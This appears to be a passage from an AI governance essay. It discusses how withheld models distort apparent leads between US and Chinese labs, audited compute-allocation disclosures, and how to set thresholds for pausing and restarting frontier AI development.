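public gap = true lead + months the follower holds its model back − months the leader holds its model back

Suppose the true lead is eight months, and the leader holds its models back for four months and the follower for one. The gap between their public models is then five months. If the leader becomes more cautious and holds its models back for six months, the public gap falls to three, and its lead appears to be shrinking even though the research gap hasn't changed. Anthropic's pause on general releases could have this effect, and an adviser who watched only public models might recommend racing in response.

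If a follower keeps its progress secret, the leader may not notice that its lead is shrinking. A follower that speeds up today may need three months to train a better model and then withhold it for another three. The leader would learn of the change after six months, halfway through the year that AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up.

Reports on internal models shorten this delay but don't remove it. Under its February policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers internal models if they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. At the recent pace of progress, the best model could have about three times the time horizon of the one described in a six-month-old report. Anthropic has also begun working with independent evaluators inside the company, who can learn of progress sooner. These evaluators can't observe Chinese labs, so a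 government would still need intelligence or an agreement with China to know how its lead is changing.

#### Verified compute disclosures

Compute records could provide an earlier signal. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and outside customers. Third-party auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. This check is essential because competitors and foreign governments have little reason to trust a company's own figures.

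Such a report would reveal a decision to slow down months before it affected the models. It would also help explain changes in speed. If a company's progress slows while its research compute stays the same, the cause is probably a technical setback or harder problems rather than a decision to slow down. If research compute falls from 60% of the total to 20%, the company has probably chosen to slow down.

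Verified disclosures would make conditional promises easier to keep. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence about them, and audited records could supply part of that evidence. Audited records could also confirm that the compute for a customer-funded safety program came from customers and went to safety.

The disclosures measure what goes into research, so they can't replace tests of the models. A company with better algorithms gets more progress from the same compute, and auditors may disagree about whether a project is mainly safety research. China would also learn more about the United States from American disclosures than the United States would learn about China. That could be worthwhile if the aim is to convince China that a slowdown is real, but the United States would need similar records from Chinese companies to know whether they had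 responded.

### Writing the triggers

The claim that a strategy will change the conditions it was chosen for could be used to justify any policy. A company can race to develop AI and claim that its success will make others more careful, or a government can race and claim that its rival will give up. An adviser who relies on such an effect should state in advance how large it will be, when it should appear and what to do if it doesn't. The adviser should also ask whether a less dangerous strategy would have most of the same effect.

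Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy, for example, by arguing that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices, partly because recruits tell the companies they turn down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing for this purpose makes others race too, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that a company can also influence others from behind, though less powerfully. So only the additional influence that comes with first place could justify racing. Anthropic could test for it by recording how quickly competitors copy its practices when it is ahead and when it isn't.

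Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This could work as a trigger only if the company said what evidence would convince it, such as a model failing the same independent alignment audit after two attempts to fix it.

A trigger for speeding up again must allow for old information and for the time it takes to restart. AI Futures Project's figures imply that, during a complete American halt, a four-month lead would shrink by about a third of a month each month and an eight-month lead by two thirds. If the United States wants to be back at full speed with two months of lead left, it can halt for this long before it has to order the restart:

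| Age of the information plus time to restart | Starting lead of four months | Starting lead of eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | No time at all | Three months |
| Two months | Four months | Seven months |

Better monitoring would therefore allow four more months of safety work without any change in the lead. The calculation assumes that China closes the gap at a steady rate. If China first used up the American discoveries it already had, it would close the gap faster in the early months, and the United States would have to restart sooner.

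Using different thresholds for tightening and relaxing a slowdown prevents constant switching. A government might tighten its limits when the lead is above six months, relax them when it is below four, and otherwise leave them unchanged. With a single threshold of five months, ordinary measurement errors could reverse the policy every quarter, and neither companies nor rivals could plan around it.

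A trigger also needs a measurement that people can agree on. Anthropic's February policy defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. People who accept METR's figures could still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, because METR used a later period as its baseline and did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI.

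AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be right at about the point where companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. But it warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached this milestone, AI may have passed more dangerous ones. Instead of waiting for agreement, a government could set a small limit now and tighten it when auditors report a specific change, such as AI doing more than an agreed share of a company's research, unless the company can show that the report is wrong.
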